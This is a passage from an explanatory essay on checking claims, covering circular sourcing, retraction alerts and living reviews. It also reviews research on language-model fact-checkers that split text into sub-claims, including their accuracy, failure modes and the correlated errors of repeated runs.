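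The glacier date also looked better supported than it was. Down to Earth attributed one forecast to a report by an international commission and another to the glaciologist Syed Hasnain. But Hasnain was the report's only credited author, and the report contains nothing resembling the magazine's quotation. New Scientist interviewed Hasnain as well, and WWF cited New Scientist. By 2005 a reader could have found the date in three publications that all traced back to Hasnain, who has since disclaimed it.

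Circular sourcing is a more extreme version of this problem, in which a claim ends up as evidence for itself. It could happen on Wikipedia like this:

1. In March, somebody adds "Closing the high street cut traffic by 40%" to the article on the campaigners' town, without a source.
2. In June, a local reporter copies the figure into a newspaper story and doesn't mention Wikipedia.
3. In September, an editor marks the sentence "citation needed". Another editor finds the newspaper story and adds it as the source.

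The sentence now has a real footnote that supports it word for word. If one reviewer checks the Wikipedia article and another checks the newspaper, each will find that the figure matches the other source, and their approvals will look like independent confirmation.

Suppose the council initially gives the figure a 50% chance of being right, and each independent source multiplies the odds that it is right by four. Two independent sources would raise the chance to 94%. If the newspaper copied Wikipedia, they count as one source at most, and the chance is no higher than 80%. If the person who wrote the sentence in March made the number up, the sources add no evidence and the chance is still 50%.

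If an editor deletes the sentence from Wikipedia, the newspaper story remains, and someone else can restore the claim by citing it as a respectable reference. But Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of an article, so an editor can check whether the sentence is older than the story. If it is, the reporter may have copied it, which is a good reason to ask where the figure came from.

### Retraction alerts and living reviews

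Corrections that go unnoticed can be sent directly to the people who need them. RetractoBot, a program from the University of Oxford, emails authors who have cited a retracted paper. In *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre report a randomised trial of these emails. They assigned 7,958 retracted papers to a group whose citing authors received emails and 7,963 to a control group. RetractoBot delivered 246,749 emails in early 2024.

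The emails made no significant difference to the number of new citations over the following year, even though 81% of the 15,667 authors who answered a survey question hadn't known about any of the retractions. But the emails went to people who had already cited the papers, whereas new citations can come from anyone in the field. The trial also didn't measure whether recipients corrected what they had already published.

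A smaller trial did track corrections to 88 reviews and guidelines that had used 27 retracted trials, mostly on bone health. Researchers judged that the findings of 45 would probably change without the retracted trials. For 86 of the publications, they emailed the authors up to three times. A year later, only nine publications had a public correction, letter or retraction. Authors whose findings were likely to change were no more likely to act than the rest, although the trial was too small to rule out a difference. Some replied that their review was too old to be worth correcting, and others that they lacked the resources to redo the analysis.

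Alerts may work better while an author is still writing. Reference managers such as Zotero and EndNote can flag retracted papers in a user's library by checking it against Retraction Watch's database. DeVito and colleagues suggest that such warnings may already be having an effect, but they haven't measured it. The warnings also depend on good records. One reader told Retraction Watch that EndNote didn't flag 47 retracted papers whose details the reader had downloaded in bulk, because the retraction appeared only in an obscure field. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) found that none of the free AI tools they tested could reliably detect or exclude retracted studies.

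Another remedy is the living review, which its authors keep updating as the evidence changes. In principle, a team is already responsible for removing a retracted trial and recalculating the result, work that authors in the email trial said they couldn't afford. But there doesn't seem to be a study of whether living reviews are corrected faster than ordinary ones. Updating a review once also isn't enough, because journals may later retract more of its trials. Xu and colleagues noticed that this had happened to some reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that regularly updates its medical reviews, after new versions had dropped the trials already retracted.

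## Can language models check the pieces?

Many of the checks described so far never happen because nobody has time for them. Giving each of twenty sub-claims to three people takes 60 reviews, while a language model can do that many in minutes. Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) found in *Peerify* that two commercial models could split a conference review into separate claims for an average of 11 and 29 cents. At that price, an editor could check every sub-claim several times and repeat the checks after each revision. But unlike Lean, a language model can approve a bad step, so the value of these checks depends on how often the models are right.

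### From a sentence to a verdict

Most automatic fact-checkers that check text piece by piece follow similar stages. Suppose one receives this sentence from a council report: "During the trial closure, traffic on the high street fell by 40% on weekdays, and it rose on Mill Road."

1. A model splits the sentence into "Traffic on the high street fell by 40%" and "It rose on Mill Road".
2. The model restores lost context. It replaces "it" with "traffic" and adds "during the trial closure" to both claims.
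3. A search for evidence finds the council's weekly traffic totals for the two streets.
4. A model compares each claim with the evidence. The high street's weekly total fell by only 29%, so the model rejects the first claim. It accepts the second.
5. The program combines the verdicts. Under the weakest-link rule, it rejects the sentence.

But the sentence was true. Traffic fell by 40% on weekdays and stayed the same at weekends, which is a 29% fall over the week if every day is equally busy. The search and the comparison worked properly, but the first stage dropped the words "on weekdays" and caused a false alarm. Dropping a qualifier can also cause a missed error. If the report had wrongly said that traffic fell by 40% "every day", and the first stage had dropped those two words, the claim might have passed.

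Sewon Min and colleagues published FActScore, an influential early system of this kind, in 2023. It splits a biography written by a language model into "atomic facts", checks each one and reports the share that the evidence supports. The score is useful for comparing models, but it weights all facts equally, so a biography with 19 correct facts and the wrong cause of death would score 95%.

### Splitting without changing the meaning

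*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) sets three requirements for the claims a program extracts from a text. The claims must be true if the text is true. Together, they must include everything verifiable in the text and leave out anything unverifiable. Each claim must also include enough context that someone can check it without reading the others or the original text.

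It is hard to tell whether a claim meets the last requirement just by reading it. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a sentence says that John Smith's support for government regulations clashed with the host's views on a podcast about electric vehicles. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a fact-checker might find that he opposes regulating healthcare and so call it false. Metropolitansky and Larson propose checking a claim with and without the missing context, and counting the omission as a fault if the verdict changes. The split that lost "on weekdays" would fail this test.

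The verdict can also stay the same for a bad reason. A program might take a sentence calling Stephen Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, extract "Miller has been described as an architect", and confirm it with a page about a John Miller who designs buildings.

Metropolitansky and Larson's own program, Claimify, sets a sentence aside if it has more than one plausible reading and the context doesn't settle which is right. This happened to at most 5.4% of sentences in tests on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. Claimify did better than earlier programs, but by standards that Metropolitansky and Larson also designed. In a review of the campaigners' argument, the sentences it set aside would be worth sending back to the campaigners, because the two possible meanings of "pollution" misled the chemist and the epidemiologist.

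For *VetScore* (2026), a system that checks answers to veterinary questions, researchers inspected how 120 passages had been split into claims. Eleven of the splits had faults, and five of those slightly changed the meaning. Correcting the faults made little difference to the scores. Still, if each split independently has a 5 in 120 chance of changing the meaning, a text with twenty passages has a 57% chance of at least one such change.

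### Does splitting improve accuracy?

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) compared checking a text whole with checking it in pieces. Some of the results are below, given as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates for supported and unsupported texts and would be 50% for guessing.

| Text | Checking model | Whole | VeriScore's split | FActScore's split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
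| Claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

FActScore splits text as finely as it can, while VeriScore keeps only verifiable claims. On the ChatGPT answers, FActScore produced an average of 8.7 claims and VeriScore produced 5.1.

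Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak checkers and hurt strong ones. That fits the Wikipedia claims, where AlignScore was barely better than guessing and gained two points from FActScore's split, while MiniCheck lost nine. On the ChatGPT answers, the method of splitting mattered more. GPT-4o-mini gained two points with one method and lost seven with the other. (By the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, it lost about two points even with the better method.)

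Hu and colleagues also looked at cases in which checking the whole text gave the right answer but splitting it gave the wrong one. The splits had lost context, used vague wording, broken simple facts into needless fragments or changed the meaning. FActScore most often produced needless fragments, while VeriScore most often left things out. When a model criticised and redid FActScore's splits of the ChatGPT answers, balanced accuracy rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the result for whole answers. Much of the harm therefore came from poor splitting that a second attempt could fix. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) argues that the best size for the pieces depends on the checker, so one fixed method won't suit every model.

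The rule for combining verdicts can also cause problems. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives a good reason to split claims into parts. If the evidence strongly supports two parts of a claim and contradicts the third, a model judging the whole claim may let the supported parts outweigh the contradicted one. But the paper describes its combining rule as a majority vote in one place and as rejection if any part is refuted in another. A majority vote would accept the claim in this example, because two of its three parts are supported.

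Hu and colleagues gave each piece a score $s$ between 0 and 1 and took the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{n}{1/s_1 + \dots + 1/s_n}$$

accepting the text if the result was above 0.5. One bad piece pulls this average down sharply when there are few pieces. With scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the mean is 0.42 and the text fails. But with seven scores of 0.9 and one of 0.2, it is 0.63 and the text passes. Splitting the sound parts more finely can therefore hide a fault.

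Tests with stricter rules haven't shown much benefit either. *MiniCheck* (2024) counted a claim as failed if any of its pieces failed, and reports that GPT-4 did almost equally well with and without splitting, but splitting cost two to four times as much. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting numerical claims into yes-or-no questions lowered accuracy because some of the questions led the model to consider side issues. Having the model reason about the whole claim several times covered the same points without splitting it.

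All of these texts were short enough for one model to handle whole, and today's models are far stronger than GPT-4. Splitting can help more when the reasoning is long. On a puzzle that needs many moves in the right order, *LEAD* (2026) found that models generally did best when made to work one step at a time, though GPT-5.2 did better on harder versions by restarting from different positions.

### The right evidence for each piece

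Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, suspected that earlier results conflicted because sub-claims often arrive with the wrong evidence. They took 399 claims from Twitter posts about breaking news and split them into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators then marked the sentences in news articles that supported or contradicted each one. A model, Qwen3-14B, judged the original claims with different kinds of help:

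| What the model received | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Whole claim and all the evidence | 0.56 |
| Sub-claims with correct verdicts, and all the evidence repeated for each | 0.59 |
| Sub-claims with correct verdicts, and separate evidence for each | 0.63 |
| Sub-claims with no verdicts, and separate evidence for each | 0.55 |

Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting a claim helps only when each sub-claim has its own evidence and a reliable verdict. The improvement from 0.56 to 0.59 could be due to chance, but the improvement to 0.63 was statistically significant. However, the model had been told the right answer for every sub-claim, so 0.63 is a best case. Without those answers, it did no better than when it checked the whole claim, even though people had picked out the evidence.

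A real system has to produce its own verdicts on the sub-claims. Qwen3-14B found only 31% of the false sub-claims, and only 28% of the sub-claims it called false were actually false. When Akhter and colleagues used its verdicts in place of the correct ones, on a smaller test set, the F1 score was 0.60 with separate evidence and 0.43 with all the evidence repeated. They recommend training checkers to answer "unverified" more readily, because a wrong verdict does more damage at the next stage than no verdict. But a more cautious program they tested recognised only 4% of the false sub-claims.

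Giving each checker separate evidence shouldn't mean hiding everything else from it. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) passed maths problems through a chain of four calls to the same model. When each call after the first could see only the previous call's notes, gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% of the problems. It solved 55.5% when every call could also see the original problem, and 79.5% in a single call with no chain. In a three-call version, one call had to list the quantities in the problem. Telling it to include "every relationship stated between them" cut the loss from 36.5 percentage points to 7.0.

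Checking a claim is different from solving a maths problem, but the same remedy is easy to apply. A program could show the checker of sub-claim 1 the traffic counts first, then the full argument, including the page of the hospital report that mentions roadworks.

### Checking research papers

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) asked two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, to review 165 whole papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The models reported 12.1% of the verified errors. Adding one sentence that told them to verify the paper's content raised this to 22.2%. Both models were well behind the best available, so these rates probably understate what models can now do. The effect of the extra sentence supports Parnas and Weiss's view that reviewers need instructions that make them do the checking.

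*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and checks a paper claim by claim. A model lists the claims, splitting any whose parts need different evidence. Four agents then check them. One compares the claims with earlier literature, another reworks the derivations, a third compares the paper with its code, and the last examines the experiments. The system also runs the authors' code when it can, but a run counts as evidence only if it uses the same data, measure and model as the claim. The system labels each claim supported, flawed, questioned or unverified, and leaves the decision about publication to people.

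Yue and colleagues tested FactReview on 300 papers. In this table, "faulty" covers claims that the annotators marked as flawed or questioned:

| System | Faulty claims labelled supported | Faulty claims caught | Sound claims labelled supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call to a model | 29.6% | 43.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Code | 16.8% | 68.9% | 80.4% |
| Codex | 15.3% | 70.6% | 81.7% |
| FactReview | 6.8% | 76.4% | 77.6% |

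Claude Code and Codex, which are general-purpose coding agents, received the same checking instructions and budget. FactReview approved fewer than half as many faulty claims as Codex did. Caution explains only part of this difference. FactReview also approved fewer sound claims and apparently left about 17% of the faulty ones unverified, but it caught more faults too.

The test may favour FactReview because the annotators started from claims its own software had extracted, although they removed bad entries and added missing ones. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, since the coding agents had instructions to check claims too.

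In a separate study of 36 papers, reviewers who used FactReview's reports found 9.4 issues per paper, compared with 5.6 when they worked independently, and spent 74.1% less time. That would be a large gain if the extra issues were real and important, but we can't tell from a count whether they were.

*Do Methods Support the Claims?* (Ballakuraya, Mahyari and Srinivasan, 2026) describes a narrower system, which checks whether a paper's methods support its claims to be new. It uses GPT-4o to extract these claims from the introduction and look in the methods section for the work meant to support them. Four scientists compared the system's comments on 20 papers with those of the human reviewers. The comments resembled the reviewers' concerns much more than comments written about other papers did, especially on novelty. But a program could resemble human reviewers and still miss the same errors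 they miss. Even so, checking whether the methods support the claims is a sensible task to assign separately.

### Checking the reviewers

Reviewers' criticisms are claims too, and a program that could spot mistaken ones would reduce false alarms. For *ReviewScore*, Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students examine reviews of 40 ICLR papers. The students judged that 15.2% of the criticisms were wrong or rested on a false premise, and that the papers already answered 26.4% of the reviewers' questions.

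Ryu and colleagues then split 422 criticisms into 1,748 premises, including unstated ones. A model writes out the premises and translates them into formal logic, and another program tests whether they guarantee the conclusion. If they don't, the model tries again. This is a promising way to expose a missing sub-claim. The campaigners' three sub-claims would fail the test, because admissions might not fall if the traffic moves to Mill Road. The model might repair the argument by adding "if these three things are true, admissions will fall". That would at least put the top step in writing, where a reviewer could reject it.

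When models judged each criticism as a whole, they seldom agreed with the students about which were mistaken. GPT-5's F1 score was 0.22. When it judged the premises separately and counted a criticism as mistaken if any premise was false, its score rose to 0.48. The other three models also improved.

However, the students also judged the premises separately in the second test, so their answers changed too. Counting a criticism as mistaken if any premise is false makes mistaken criticisms more common, and that alone can raise an F1 score. If each criticism has four premises and 5% of premises are independently false, about 19% of criticisms contain a false one. A program that called everything false would then score 0.10 on the premises and 0.31 on the criticisms. But GPT-5's agreement with the students on a five-point scale also rose, from a kappa of 0.18 to 0.35, and kappa adjusts for chance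 agreement. The gain is therefore probably real, though people may also have judged single premises more consistently.

Two related systems compare reviewers' claims with the paper under review. In *PEERISPECT*, Ghorbanpour, Sadeghian and colleagues (2026) first tested theirs on 500 claims taken from the papers themselves, and it correctly labelled up to 90.5% of them as supported. This test was easy, since a program that labelled every claim as supported would have scored 100%. On 150 claims from real reviews, with four possible labels, the best version was right only 28.7% of the time.

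Peerify, by many of the same researchers, is a larger test that uses 800 claims that reviewers made about 84 papers. People labelled 300 of the claims, and no model matched more than 38% of their labels, even when given the whole paper. Always answering "partially supported" would have matched 36%.

These poor results may partly reflect the labels, which came from the authors' replies to the reviewers. The models didn't see those replies, and an author may dispute a fair criticism or concede one that the paper can't settle. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues also produced labels for the 800 claims based on the paper itself, and these matched the reply-based labels only 22% of the time. The best model scored 51% against the paper-based labels. That is still too low for an editor to rely on, but it suggests that much of the apparent failure came from asking the models to predict the authors' replies.

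### Many copies of one model

A language model can easily check a sub-claim ten times, but the checks aren't independent, because every copy of the model was trained on the same data and may overlook the same things. FactReview's four agents specialise in different kinds of evidence, but they all ran on GPT-5.5 in the tests, so they may share its weaknesses.

Suppose a model catches 70 of 100 faults on average. If its misses were random, three runs would catch about 97, counting a fault as caught when any run reports it. If the model instead always misses the same 20 faults and has an 87.5% chance of catching each of the other 80, one run still catches 70 on average, but three runs catch almost 80, and further runs can't catch more than 80. Adding three runs of an equally good second model, whose 20 always-missed faults are independent of the first's, would raise the total to about 96.

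False alarms can repeat too. A model that misreads the units in the pollution data may do so every time, and a majority vote among three copies would then repeat the mistake.

*LEAD* found that o4-mini's and GPT-5.2's failures on a puzzle were concentrated on particular steps, and that the hard steps varied considerably between models. This limited overlap is encouraging for anyone who wants to combine models, but the finding comes from solving one puzzle, and their errors may overlap more when they review arguments.

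Peerify offers a rough measurement closer to peer review. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, models from different companies, each labelled the 800 claims from the authors' replies. They agreed on 60%. A person settled the other 320 cases, choosing GPT-5-mini's answer in 49%, Claude's in 43% and neither in 8%. So the two models often made different mistakes, and comparing their labels revealed many errors that would have gone unnoticed with either model alone.

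Under this procedure, no one reviews the cases in which both models give the same wrong answer. In the hand-labelled sample of 300, 9.7% of the final labels were wrong. If the models agreed on 60% of the sample and all of the errors came from those cases, they were both wrong in about 16% of the cases on which they agreed. The true figure may be lower, because the person settling disagreements may have made some of the errors. An editor who uses two models should therefore have someone check a sample of the sub-claims on which they agree.

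Running the same model twice and applying Pólya's formula wouldn't reveal the faults it can't detect either. In the example with 100 faults, the formula would estimate a total of 80, the number the model can detect. To find out about the other 20, the editor would have to use a different reviewer or plant errors of that kind, as the BMJ did.
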